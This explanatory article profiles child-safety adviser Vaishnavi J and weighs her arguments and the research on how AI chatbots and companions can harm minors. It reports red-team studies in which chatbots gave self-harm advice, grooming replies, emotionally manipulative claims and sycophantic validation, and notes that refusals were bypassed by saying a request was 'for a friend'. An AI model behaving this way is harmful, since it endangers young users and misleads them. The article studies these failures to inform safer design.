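# Vaishnavi J on the risks of AI companions and chatbots for minors

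## Who is Vaishnavi J, and what does she bring to the debate about chatbots?

Vaishnavi J is an adviser on children's online safety. She founded and runs Vyanams Strategies (Vys), a consultancy that helps companies, charities and governments design digital products for children and teenagers. Before that she led youth policy at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Since 2024 she has applied that experience to AI chatbots. She argues that the way a chatbot responds can harm a young user, even when it produces nothing its maker's rules forbid. She also argues that better design would do more for minors than a ban.

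### Career

Her first job after college was at Disney Imagineering, the studio that designs Disney's parks and resorts. She told Navaroli (2025), on the technology policy podcast series *Through to Thriving*, that the job taught her that a company can keep children safe and still be inventive and successful. Much of her advice to companies still assumes that safety and commercial success go together.

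At Google, Vaishnavi J became child safety lead for a strategy team that covered Asia-Pacific, the Middle East, Africa and Russia. She then joined Twitter in Singapore and later moved to San Francisco for a more global role. *Vaishnavi J*, a profile by the responsible technology nonprofit All Tech Is Human, lists her as Twitter's first head of safety for Asia-Pacific. She also led the company's policies on video, according to the Family Online Safety Institute's profile, also titled *Vaishnavi J*. According to her work history on Graphite, a site for freelance consultants, she developed Twitter's rules on bullying, suicide and self-injury, and built a method for product teams to rate a harm by its severity and frequency and then choose from a range of responses.

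She then became Instagram's head of safety and wellbeing, and her job later grew to cover youth policy for all of Meta's apps. Her team advised on age verification, parental supervision and what the apps should recommend to users of different ages. It also assessed the risks of new generative AI features.

The profiles disagree about some dates. Graphite puts her move to Meta in 2020, while Leimena's *Vaishnavi J*, a conference biography, has her at Twitter from 2020 to 2023 and at Meta from 2022. Both give 2023 as the year she left Meta. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only in November 2022, so she learned how a large platform works from the inside before teenagers took up chatbots in large numbers. She must have learned what she knows about chatbots since then mainly from consulting.

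The founding year of Vys is also unclear. Graphite lists the firm from September 2023, and by February 2024 All Tech Is Human's *Trust and Safety Leader Interview* was introducing her as its founder. In Pondering AI's *Safety by Design with Vaishnavi J*, a podcast episode released in December 2024, she called the firm "about 11 months old", which points to January 2024. In September 2025 she told Navaroli she had decided to start it "last year". She probably began consulting under the name in late 2023 and dates the firm from around the start of 2024.

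### What Vys sells, and to whom

Vys sells help with building products that children use. It provides content policies (a company's rules on what its product may show or say), workflows for the staff who enforce them, safety strategy, and advice on features. Its clients include companies, civil society groups and governments. Many of the companies are small or medium-sized and cannot yet afford their own safety specialist, so Vys works with them part-time until they are ready to launch. Vaishnavi J described the firm to Navaroli as "your fractional product managers and policy experts".

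Vys regularly works on chatbots. It has written several content policies for them and guidelines for enforcing those policies at scale. It also does red teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Demand seems healthy. In the summer of 2026, Quire's *Congress Continues Debates Over the KIDS Act and KOSA*, from the firm's newsletter, described a busy month of age-related work for a range of clients and a workshop on safety frameworks for AI applications.

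She advises the kind of company she writes about, which gives her knowledge that most outside critics lack. It also gives her a commercial interest in design remedies, because Vys sells design work. This interest is sometimes easy to see. When Navaroli asked what she would do if she could regulate youth safety in the United States, she said she would start by finding out what young people across the country experience and by designing with them. She would then spend heavily on working with the trust and safety community, her own profession, which writes and enforces platforms' rules. On Pondering AI she said that age-appropriate products drive growth and that the market has significant evidence for this, but she supported the claim with reasoning and her experience with clients and gave no figures.

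Strict laws can also bring Vys business, though. All Tech Is Human lists age assurance (any method of establishing a user's age or age group) among the firm's specialities, and a ban on minors could hardly work without it. She has also described a kind of panic among companies that cannot keep up with new regulation and come to Vys for help. If her business influences her judgement at all, it probably makes her favour answers that take expertise to carry out over either banning a product for children or leaving it alone.

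She argues that people like her should be heard because of what she calls an asymmetry of expertise. She told Navaroli that most of the people who understand how these products work are inside private companies, while government and civil society have the job of checking those companies. A regulator who does not know what a product could do differently will choose from the few remedies that are visible from outside. This point is fair whatever her motives. She is also open about the limits of her expertise. Vys does no academic research, and she says it relies on researchers and civil society groups to understand what young people go through. Her claims about how companies build products therefore deserve more weight than her claims about what products do to children, where she is passing on other people's findings.

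### Companions, general chatbots and how many teenagers use them

An AI companion is a chatbot built or used mainly for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. The usual examples are Replika and Character.AI, where users talk with fictional personas. A general chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is an assistant for many tasks. The distinction depends on how a chatbot is used as well as on the product, since a student can ask ChatGPT about quadratic equations and later about a break-up.

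There is good data on how many teenagers use general chatbots. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026, giving ChatGPT, Gemini and similar products as examples. Its report, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), found that 71 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds and 77 percent of 16- to 17-year-olds had used one. An earlier Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers (2025) found a slightly lower figure, 64 percent, with about three in ten using chatbots daily. The newest figures, from 27 October 2026, are in *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) by the Youth AI Safety Institute, which belongs to Common Sense Media. It found that 77 percent of teenagers had used an AI chatbot or companion in their free time and 47 percent did so at least weekly. The institute counted chatbots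 and companions together, so its figures don't show how many teenagers use companions.

The widely quoted figure that 72 percent of US teenagers have used AI companions comes from a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 teenagers. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Social AI Companions* repeats it, along with a figure of 52 percent for regular use, meaning at least a few times a month. The survey's definition of a companion is ambiguous. A presentation by Michael Robb, who co-authored the survey, reproduces part of the wording that respondents saw. It told them they could use AI companions to chat about their day, talk through feelings, customise a digital companion or role-play with characters. The survey excluded tools "that just answer questions", but a teenager who had once told ChatGPT about a bad day could reasonably have answered yes. Journalists read the definition in opposite ways.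 Futurism contrasted companions with general chatbots like ChatGPT, whereas Perez (2025), in *72% of U.S. teens have used AI companions, study finds*, noted that the definition could include ChatGPT or Claude when people use them for personal conversation.

Narrower questions give much smaller numbers. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reports that 59 percent of teenagers in Pew's 2025 survey had used ChatGPT and only 9 percent Character.AI. Even that 9 percent is probably out of date, because Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025. Asking teenagers what they use chatbots for avoids having to sort the products. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 57 percent had used them to search for information and 54 percent for schoolwork. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports the companion-like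 uses from the same study, which were casual conversation (16 percent) and emotional support or advice (12 percent).

Common Sense Media's 2026 survey again produced higher figures. Among AI users, 39 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds and 48 percent of 16- to 17-year-olds had at some point discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI. About nine in ten teenagers in the survey use AI, so that is roughly 35 and 44 percent of everyone in those age groups. The gap between these figures and Pew's 12 percent is probably due largely to wording, since "discussing" a problem covers more than seeking support.

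There is no reliable current figure for companion apps alone. Most American teenagers use general chatbots, and a minority, somewhere between an eighth and two-fifths, have turned to AI about emotional matters. Far fewer prefer it to people. When Common Sense Media asked 9- to 17-year-olds whom they would talk to first about their feelings, 5 percent chose a chatbot. The figures support Vaishnavi J's choice to address AI products in general, not only those sold as companions.

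### The 2024 framework

She set out her approach to AI in *Building a Framework for Designing Age-Appropriate AI*, published in the May 2024 issue of Quire, the Vys newsletter. The essay opens with a dispute about phones. That March, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt had published *The Anxious Generation*, which argues that smartphones caused a "great rewiring" of childhood. The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in *Nature* that there was no evidence of platforms rewiring children's brains or driving an epidemic of mental illness. Matti Vuorre and Andrew Przybylski of the Oxford Internet Institute reported that internet use is generally associated with greater wellbeing.

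Vaishnavi J thinks both camps wrongly leave "no significant role for companies in supporting young people's well-being". One camp sees little harm and so asks for little change. The other wants the technology out of children's lives, which gives nobody a reason to improve it. Her evidence against Haidt's side is that the website for his book called for action from parents, educators, young people and legislators, but not from technology companies. The omission is telling, although legislators who act will usually place duties on companies. She has less evidence against the other side. The statements she quotes from Odgers and the Oxford researchers concern what the data show, and someone can doubt that phones caused a mental health crisis and still believe that companies owe children a better product. Her criticism is a better description of how the public argument had gone than of what these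 researchers believe.

Her account of the history is more persuasive. For about 25 years, she writes, society let companies choose their own responsibilities and asked parents to do the rest. When reports showed that recommendation systems were leading children to harmful material, companies mostly responded with more parental controls, and only recently began to rank such material lower or restrict it by age. On Pondering AI she compared this with buying baby food, where parents choose among the jars but assume someone has already made sure that none contain sawdust.

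For generative AI she hoped to head off a repeat of the phone dispute by being specific. The method has two steps. Vys first listed the tasks that large AI models can perform for children, with examples to consider when planning safeguards. It then asked which of a child's rights most need protection at each age and stage of development, drawing on existing documents such as the UN's general comment on children's rights in the digital environment, the UK Children's Code and the EU AI Act. The rights fall into four groups:

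- privacy and expression
- fairness and equity
- safety and wellbeing
- transparency and accountability

Starting from tasks rather than products has an advantage, because it does not depend on whether a company calls its chatbot a companion. If the task is talking over a personal problem, for example, someone applying the framework would ask the same questions about Character.AI and ChatGPT, and would expect different answers for a child of 10 and a teenager of 16.

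In the same example, these rights can conflict. Privacy and expression are reasons to let a 16-year-old ask about sexuality without a parent finding out, but safety and wellbeing are reasons for somebody to know if the conversation turns to self-harm. The essay notes that the four groups overlap, but its examples are of rights that support one another, as when transparency supports fairness. It does not explain which right should take priority when two conflict.

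She tends to handle such conflicts by looking for an earlier point at which to step in, as her remarks to Navaroli about encrypted messaging show. A platform can check whether an adult who contacts a child has already drawn complaints, and so protect the child without reading the messages. That solution does not carry over easily to chatbots, because the child is talking to the product itself. Its maker already processes every message and still faces the hard decision of what to do about a worrying one.

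The full framework may deal with this, but the newsletter carried only an abridged and more abstract version. Vaishnavi J told Pondering AI that Vys had developed the framework for a client and could release a shortened form. The full version has finer age ranges, specific aspects of AI models to consider and an additional model for product development. Vys still relies on the framework, and a 2026 issue of Quire refers companies to it for guidance on reducing the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Leaving out the finer age ranges is a major omission for a method based on age, because they would show where Vys thinks a safeguard suited to a 10-year-old becomes an intrusion on a 16-year-old.

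## How does she think chatbots can harm young people?

In September 2025, sixteen months after publishing the framework, Vaishnavi J gave a plainer account of the risks in an interview with the Family Online Safety Institute, FOSI's *A Conversation with Vaishnavi J on Chatbots*. She described four ways a chatbot can harm a child:

- The child takes fluent, personal replies for understanding or care, and comes to rely on them too much.
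- Ordinary curiosity pushes the chatbot into giving self-harm advice or encouraging sexual exploitation.
- The same question gets a safe answer once and an unsafe one the next time.
- The child confides something sensitive without knowing how the company will store or use it.

On 30 September she followed this with *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (2025), an essay for the website Tech Policy Press. In it, she named the design choices that make a chatbot feel like a companion and argued that a chatbot can do damage without producing anything a moderator would remove.

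### Mistaking fluency for care

She told FOSI that her main concern was children mistaking a chatbot's fluent, personal tone for real understanding. They may believe its answers are always correct, which is a risk even for children who only want homework help. They may also believe the chatbot "cares", which can lead to emotional dependency, where a child relies on it for comfort or connection in a way that crowds out other people or is hard to stop.

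She thinks children form attachments easily. At a 2025 event described in MediaPost's *Raising Resilient Kids In A Digital World* (2025), she said a child will get attached to a spoon "if it pays enough attention". She had earlier told Pondering AI that research on voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa had already shown children forming attachments to technology. Nomisha Kurian's research similarly found that children are particularly likely to treat chatbots as lifelike confidantes, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI Chatbots have shown they have an ‘empathy gap’*.

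Confusion is probably only part of the explanation, though. Figueroa (2026), who worked with the nonprofit Hopelab and Stanford researchers, reports on interviews with 48 people aged 14 to 22. Some knew they were talking to software but still feared becoming dependent on it. One girl did not want to get attached because the servers might shut down. Another described her reliance as "kind of unhealthy". Vaishnavi J's explanation therefore seems to fit young children better than older teenagers. She recommends reminders that a chatbot is not human, but these may do little for a 16-year-old who already knows.

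In the essay, she blames three design features for making chatbots feel like companions: "24/7 availability, persistent memory, and unflagging agreeableness". A chatbot replies at two in the morning, when a child's friends are asleep. If it remembers earlier chats, it can bring up last week's quarrel. It also rarely objects to anything, whereas she notes that healthy friendships include pauses and gentle challenge.

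Some evidence supports each of these. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), an analysis of teen-relevant Reddit discussions about companion chatbots, identified 53 topics and connected emotional attachment to role-play, memory and dependence. It also describes constant availability as part of the chatbots' appeal to teenagers. The analysis shows how dependency can develop, but it can't be used to estimate how often it does, because people who post about their chatbots are not a random sample.

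One of Figueroa's interviewees complained that an overly agreeable "yes ma'am" chat fed her delusions. A young adult described telling a chatbot about minor conflicts and being told immediately that the other person was mistreating them. A chatbot that always takes the user's side may make friends look worse as well as offering an alternative to them. But one teenager in the same interviews wanted chatbots to sound more like a friend texting, which would presumably strengthen users' attachment to them.

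This may matter more for young people. The psychiatrist Nina Vasan told Stanford Medicine (2025) that companions mimic emotional intimacy at an age when the brain regions behind impulse control and emotional regulation are still developing. Brookings, a US think tank, argues that a chatbot has no needs or feelings to hurt, so a child who talks to one gets no practice in looking after someone else's. It is not yet known whether that changes how children develop.

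Vaishnavi J writes that each of the three features can "support resilience or entrench harm", depending on the boundaries around it. The benefits she sees come from much the same features. She told FOSI that an endlessly patient chatbot lets a child ask silly questions without embarrassment. It can help with reading, writing and problem-solving at the child's own pace, and she mentioned early pilots in which chatbot tutors improved language learning and fluency in maths, though she did not name them. Children can also invent stories with a chatbot or talk to a historical character. All this is free or cheap, which matters to families who can't pay for a tutor. So to judge whether a product is harmful, a parent or regulator would need to know what the child uses it for and how it responds, as well as what features it has.

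### Boundary-testing and uneven answers

Vaishnavi J says that children testing limits, a "very natural behavior", can be enough to make a chatbot unsafe. Her evidence is Vys's own red teaming. Other organisations have published figures, but she does not say which models the firm tested, how many prompts it used or how often the models failed, so readers cannot tell whether such failures are common or rare.

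The most alarming findings come from *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, a 2025 investigation of Character.AI by the parents' advocacy group ParentsTogether Action and its partner, Heat Initiative. Adult researchers posed as five children aged 12 to 15 and spent about 50 hours talking to 50 popular chatbots. They registered the accounts to minors and stated the child's age early in each conversation. They logged 669 harmful replies, roughly one every five minutes. Of these, 296 involved grooming or sexual exploitation, 173 emotional manipulation, and 98 violence or harm to the child or others. The remaining 102 involved mental health risks or racism and hate speech.

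The rate is not an estimate of what an ordinary child would encounter, because the researchers tried 50 chatbots for 15 minutes each, dropped 24, and continued with those that offered ideas and asked questions. They also sometimes raised sensitive subjects themselves. In other conversations the chatbot raised them first, so Vaishnavi J's account, in which the child steers the conversation toward such subjects, is too mild on this point. The figures predate Character.AI's decision to bar minors from open-ended chat.

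For *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit, tested a general chatbot using three invented 13-year-olds, one with suicidal thoughts, one fixated on losing weight and one curious about drink and drugs. Researchers wrote 20 prompts for each and ran every prompt 20 times through the API, the interface that developers use. CCDH judged 53 percent of the 1,200 replies harmful. The prompts all concerned dangerous subjects, so this is not the failure rate for ordinary conversations, and the API may not behave exactly like the ChatGPT app. More telling for her argument, researchers could get round a refusal by claiming the request was "for a friend" or "for a presentation", which plenty of 13-year-olds would think to do.

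*Child AI Safety* (Mock and Parham, 2026), an article from the AI testing company Vals AI, cites a smaller study with similar results. Researchers presented risky ideas from fictional teenagers to ten chatbots built for therapy or companionship, and the chatbots supported the idea in 19 of 60 cases. Together, these tests give good support to her claim that a chatbot can give a young user dangerous replies without any sophisticated attack.

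Her point about unpredictable answers is easier to explain than to measure. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and usually picks among them with some randomness, so the same question can produce different replies. Suppose a question gets an unsafe answer one time in 20, independently each time. A parent who tries it once will probably see nothing wrong, but if 20 children each ask it once, the chance that at least one gets an unsafe answer is about 64 percent.

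CCDH was right to repeat its prompts to study this, but its summary gives only the overall rate. That rate, 53 percent, could mean that about 32 of the 60 prompts failed every time, or that every prompt failed about half the time. Only the second would be the inconsistency that worries Vaishnavi J. The breakdown also matters to companies, because a failure that happens every time is far easier to fix than an occasional one.

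### Private information and "unique developmental needs"

The privacy risk gets the least attention in her account. She told FOSI that children may trust a chatbot with highly sensitive information without realising how the company might store or use it. Tests with invented children can't check this, because they record only the chatbot's replies. Some support comes from Netsafe (2026), a New Zealand online safety organisation, which surveyed 1,202 young people and found that a third never check what information AI tools collect, adjust their privacy settings or check whether a tool suits their age. The privacy risk is also tied to dependency, because the memory that makes a chatbot feel like a friend requires the company to keep some record of the child's secrets.

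Other young people understand the problem well. Figueroa's interviewees worried about leaks and what companies would do with their data. Vaishnavi J told Navaroli that she avoids calling children vulnerable and prefers to say they have "unique developmental needs", because they are more vulnerable than adults in some ways and more discerning in others. Her example was an altered photograph released by the British royal family, which she says children recognised as a fake before the news agencies did. On Pondering AI, she called the American attitude to young people very paternalistic and said they resist misinformation better than some older groups.

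She isn't strict about the vocabulary. In that same interview she said children have "a certain state of vulnerability", and in her September essay she warns of defaults that "magnify vulnerability". But the preference fits her wider argument. People who see children mainly as vulnerable will tend to keep them away from a product, while those who see them as having particular needs will ask whether the product meets those needs. The royal photograph is a weak example for chatbots, though, because a teenager could be very good at spotting a fake and still struggle to resist a companion that is always available and never cross.

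### Harm without prohibited content

Vaishnavi J's argument centres on dependency. Unlike self-harm advice or sexual role-play with a child, dependency is not an output that a content policy can forbid outright. She writes that an AI companion may encourage unhealthy reliance, mirror a user's despair or mishandle a disclosure even if it never produces "reportable 'harmful content'".

She first held a version of this view about social media. On Pondering AI, she described work with researchers on how young people perceive harm. Those who had spent years in online games often shrugged off violent threats, which platforms punish most severely. They could be hurt much more when somebody tagged only three of the four friends in a photograph, which platforms had no rule against.

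Safety tools miss more of the harm from chatbots than from social networks. Companies took these tools from social networks, where they count user reports, moderation flags and removed posts. They need an offending item and usually a complaint about it. She gives the example of a teenager who tells a chatbot they are lonely. If it responds warmly and encourages them to talk to people offline, that may help. If it refuses flatly or changes the subject, the teenager may feel dismissed and look for comfort somewhere riskier. Neither reply would appear on a moderation dashboard, and a filter that looked only for forbidden content would allow the flat refusal.

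*Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) supports her description of existing safeguards. It lists the categories of Google Gemini's safety filters as harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, but classes emotional dependency as a risk that depends on the user's state.

Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) argue, much as Vaishnavi J does, that many failures "do not begin with explicitly prohibited content". Their benchmark, *CAREBench*, has 500 test prompts, some imitating children and others imitating people trying to exploit them. One of its twelve risk areas is emotional dependency, where a good reply steers the child towards human support. Seven leading models gave unacceptable replies to between 2 and 58 percent of all prompts. These figures include other risks, such as requests for help with grooming, so they do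 not measure dependency alone. Still, the large gap between models suggests that developers have a good deal of control over how their products respond, which helps Vaishnavi J's case for better design.

The study also shows why it is hard to write rules against this sort of harm. When a second parent judged a sample of the replies, the two parents agreed only 78 percent of the time. For emotional dependency, the researchers relied on a single clinical psychologist. A company that wanted to ban replies that deepen dependency would first have to define them.

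The newest test is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from October 2026. OpenAI launched a teen mode on 18 August, and the institute ran the same prompts before and after the launch, more than 4,000 in total. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, but in teen mode it failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that testers thought were needed. It also still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it like a person. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, adds that some testers discussed self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for an hour without triggering an alert to the linked parent. The institute takes money from technology companies, including makers of products it evaluates, but says it keeps full editorial control.

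This roughly fits Vaishnavi J's argument. The safeguard against plainly forbidden content held, but those that depended on interpreting a conversation were much less reliable. Common Sense Media (2025) had found the same weakness across several chatbots, which missed "breadcrumbs" of a mental health crisis and were distracted by details. Mock and Parham report that models often kept to a boundary when someone asked directly for a therapist or romantic partner, but were less consistent when the role developed from coaching, grief support or fiction. They have not yet published rates.

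Her claim needs qualifying because what counts as prohibited depends on the rules, which have changed since she wrote. OpenAI now says that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence in users under 18. The ParentsTogether researchers could also label individual replies as manipulative when a chatbot claimed to be human or to feel abandoned, and a company can forbid such replies. Her argument is strongest for conversations in which each reply looks reasonable but hundreds of them together cause harm.

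### Evidence on long-term dependency

None of these tests can show that kind of harm, because the testers were adults or software and most exchanges lasted minutes or hours. The ParentsTogether researchers all reported some compulsion to chat longer than they had meant to. That is suggestive, but it is little evidence of how a year of use would affect a teenager.

Longer studies have had mixed results. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Sustained use predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans, which is the pattern Vaishnavi J fears. But nearly two-thirds of the original group had dropped out, and people chose how much to use the app, so other differences between heavy and light users may explain part of the result.

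A randomised trial avoids that last problem, and it found much less. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks after the study, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. However, three weeks is short, and an average can hide serious harm to a few people.

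Those few may be in trouble before they start using chatbots. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* found that adolescents who had experienced more emotional abuse were more anxious and more dependent on AI. The researchers measured everything at one time, so they could not tell whether distress leads to dependence or the reverse. If distress comes first, a chatbot might still make things worse, but taking it away would not solve the original problem.

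Much of the other research concerns adults, and *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) cautions that findings about adults' dependence may not apply to teenagers. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) describes documented emotional harms among both adults and minors but calls the scientific evidence on minors limited. Vaishnavi J's account of how dependence could develop is plausible, and good evidence shows that chatbots sometimes respond in the ways she describes. But nobody has yet shown how many young people become dependent as a result, or for how long.

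## What does she want companies to build and measure?

Vaishnavi J wants companies to look for emotional dependency because a content filter can't catch it. In her September 2025 essay, she argues that they should treat intimacy, the closeness a user feels to a chatbot, as a safety matter and test how their products handle it.

### Testing intimacy

Vys has worked with companies to simulate conversations in which a young user confides in a chatbot or comes to trust it. In one scenario a user discloses self-harm, in another a grooming script passes for trust-building, and in a third the user asks the chatbot to keep a secret from adults. Secrets are probably the hardest to write a rule for. A 15-year-old could open with the same request whether she wants to hide a crush from her parents or an adult she met online. She is entitled to some privacy in the first case and may be in danger in the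 second.

She models a good chatbot reply on human friendship, which includes pauses and gentle challenge. She wants chatbots to add friction when a conversation grows intense, point the user towards other people and offline support, and set limits without seeming to punish. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* gives a developmental reason for this. When a friend reacts in a way a teenager didn't expect, the mismatch prompts the teenager to rethink and adjust. A chatbot that always agrees offers less of that practice. This is a good reason to think friction might help, but the research is on how adolescents learn from people, and friction added to a chatbot may not work the same way.

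She also cares about how a chatbot refuses. She says OpenAI's promise that ChatGPT would not flirt with minors looks like a clear win on paper, but that a flat, judgemental "no" can leave a teenager feeling shut out, while a gentle deflection can keep their trust and still move the conversation on. She writes, without giving figures, that teenagers in Vys's red teaming judged whether the system was worth confiding in by the tone of its refusals. Researchers could check this by giving teenagers differently worded refusals and recording whether they carry on, leave or try another chatbot.

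### What the dashboard misses

Her example of the lonely teenager shows why she wants new measures. Suppose two 15-year-olds each tell a chatbot they feel lonely. The first gets a sympathetic reply and a suggestion to message someone from the football team, sends four more messages and logs off to do it. The second gets a stock refusal, rephrases the request four times and logs off to look for comfort on an anonymous forum. The company's records show one session, five messages and nothing flagged for each teenager.

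Engagement metrics can even reward the worst reply. A chatbot that told the teenager nobody else understood them might keep them typing until midnight, and it would then score higher than both of the others on time spent. She writes that in a social media feed, such numbers could at least stand in for relevance or popularity. They are much less informative about a relationship between one person and a machine.

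A company that followed her advice might therefore look less successful at first. She told Pondering AI that safer design can shorten each session but retain users for longer. A product manager whose bonus depends on daily use would want evidence of that benefit, but she admitted that it is very hard to quantify.

She does not specify the new indicators. She writes that Vys has "some interesting preliminary findings" and calls for independent studies by academics with access to platform data. Her one hint is that an empathetic reply with a nudge offline may reduce "repeated risky prompts". Counting those prompts wouldn't be enough, because a teenager who has given up on the chatbot also stops sending them. A useful measure would have to record what the chatbot replied, what the teenager did next and how the pattern changed over weeks. It would also have to show whether the teenager was seeing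 more or less of other people, which usually means asking the teenager.

Some evaluators are working on part of this. Vals AI plans to measure how a conversation develops, including cases where individually reasonable replies add up to an unhealthy exchange. Such tests can use invented users. Following real teenagers would mean analysing some of their most private conversations, and she does not discuss in her essay how a company should do that without creating the surveillance she warns about elsewhere. Studying volunteers would be less intrusive, though the most dependent teenagers might not volunteer.

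### When warmth makes things worse

Her preferred reply to the lonely teenager begins with empathy, but empathy may be part of the problem for some users. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen. Someone who fears abandonment asks a chatbot whether it really cares. It strongly reassures them, they rely on it more, and soon they need reassurance again. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) asks whether they have touched something contaminated. Being told not to worry relieves them, which teaches them to ask again.

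The researchers built an automated audit, SIM-VAIL, to look for such loops. A language model played 30 kinds of user, each combining one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment) with one of six aims, such as getting permission for something risky or becoming emotionally close to the chatbot. Each simulated user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, producing 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Another model scored each exchange from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of mental-health risk selected by three psychiatrists.

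The chatbots gave concerning replies to almost every kind of user, and the replies tended to get worse as a conversation went on. Overall risk was highest for users with psychosis or mania, and also high when users wanted the chatbot to glorify their condition or be someone they could depend on. Newer models were generally safer than older ones, except for xAI's Grok models.

This is good evidence that supportive behaviour can go wrong, but it can't show how often real teenagers come to harm. The users were simulated, and the researchers defined them by vulnerability and aim, not by age. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best of the nine chatbots tested, but it may have had an advantage because it also played the users. The scoring is less of a worry because judge models from two companies largely agreed.

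Weilnhammer and colleagues also warn that reducing one kind of harm could increase another, but the evidence for this is weaker. Across the 13 scores, a single scale from good therapeutic quality to generally concerning behaviour explained 62 percent of the variation. A second pattern, which separated harms such as dependence from harms such as stigma, explained under 9 percent. So chatbots that did badly in one respect usually did badly in others too. They did not alter any chatbots to test whether fixing one problem caused another.

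Vaishnavi J's call for friction answers much of the objection. She never asked for unlimited warmth, and gentle challenge would interrupt a loop of validation. Her advice to add friction as intensity builds also fits the finding that risk accumulates. But in one group of conversations, the risk rose right after the first exchange and stayed high, so a chatbot that waited for intensity to build would act too late.

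The harder problem is that users need different kinds of friction. A pause might help someone in a manic state slow down, while a person who fears abandonment could take it as rejection. Reassurance that would comfort most teenagers could lead one with OCD to keep checking. To get this right, a chatbot would have to infer a lot about the user's state of mind. Her tests of intimacy would need to include users with different vulnerabilities, and her essay doesn't say whether Vys's tests do.

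### Defaults, redirection and parents

In her interview with FOSI, she also wants policymakers to encourage more conventional safeguards: settings that suit a child's age from the start, limits on personalisation, and refusals that send a child with a potentially harmful query to a more reliable source. A chatbot can also send students back to their parents for important questions. Limits on personalisation are the most relevant to dependency, since a chatbot that knows less about a child is less able to simulate intimacy. But they also make a chatbot a worse tutor if it forgets which fractions a child finds difficult.

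She also wants independent experts to test the products, which would help close the gap in expertise between governments and companies. Independent testing could also produce findings that outsiders can check, unlike the findings from Vys's red teaming.

She says the most important parental control is "a connected, curious parent" who asks how a child uses chatbots without judging them. This advice is sensible and free to try. But it does the least for the teenagers who need the most help, because a child who is afraid of a parent is unlikely to show them the chat. Her insistence that companies provide a basic level of safety therefore matters most when a parent can't or won't help.

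### Age prediction and privacy

Safeguards for minors only work if a company knows which users are minors. OpenAI chose age prediction, which infers from behaviour whether a user is probably under 18. Vaishnavi J points out that prediction matters more for ChatGPT than for most platforms, because few other checks limit a child's access to it. She asks how accurate the system needs to be, given that it can mistake a 13-year-old for an adult, what should happen when it is unsure, and how teenagers, parents and regulators can contest a wrong result. She does not propose an acceptable error rate.

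OpenAI has answered some of them. According to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), its system uses the account's age, when and how the account is used, and the user's stated age. If the user's age is uncertain, the system applies the teen protections. An adult wrongly placed in teen mode can get out by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that predictions can change over time, and that a user who is moved into teen mode receives an email and a prompt to verify their age.

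The selfie check deals with the less dangerous mistake, which is treating adults as teens. Some adults get stuck in teen mode, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports, and some object to giving up privacy to leave it. But they know something is wrong and want to fix it. A 13-year-old whom ChatGPT treats as an adult may be delighted, and the child's parents may never find out.

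The best available figure for that second mistake comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report of March 2026, summarised by The Decoder and Sherwood News. According to the report, the system classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. The Decoder also reports roughly 100 million weekly users under 18. If the error rate applied to all of them, about 12 million would get the adult version. The true number is probably lower, because teenagers who give their real age go into teen mode without any prediction, and OpenAI may have improved the system since.

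A later test was less encouraging. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the full assessment behind the October results, testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then behaved like young teenagers, sending about 1,000 prompts over seven days about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. No account moved into teen mode, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. A week may be too short for a system that relies partly on long-term patterns, but the result is still hard to reconcile with a promise to choose the safer option when in doubt.

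OpenAI describes safety and privacy as being in tension. Vaishnavi J calls that framing "not entirely wrong" but wants the industry to stop treating the two as zero-sum. She points to cryptographic proofs, which can confirm that someone is over 18 without revealing who they are, and to estimating age on the user's device, so that the raw data doesn't have to leave it. Both could reduce the data a company has to collect.

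She is right that better technology can improve both, but a company still has to choose how to use it. She concedes that collecting less data can make predictions less accurate, and that analysing behaviour comes close to surveillance. A stricter threshold will also identify more children but require more adults to take a selfie to verify their age. The European Data Protection Board, quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache*, holds that age assurance must be "the least intrusive possible". Predicting age spares most adults an identity check, but it requires analysing how everyone uses the product.

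### How OpenAI's protections compare

OpenAI now offers versions of much of what she describes. The company had already announced plans for linked accounts, blackout hours and distress alerts when she wrote her essay in response, so she did not prompt those first features. The later overlap does not show that she influenced the company either.

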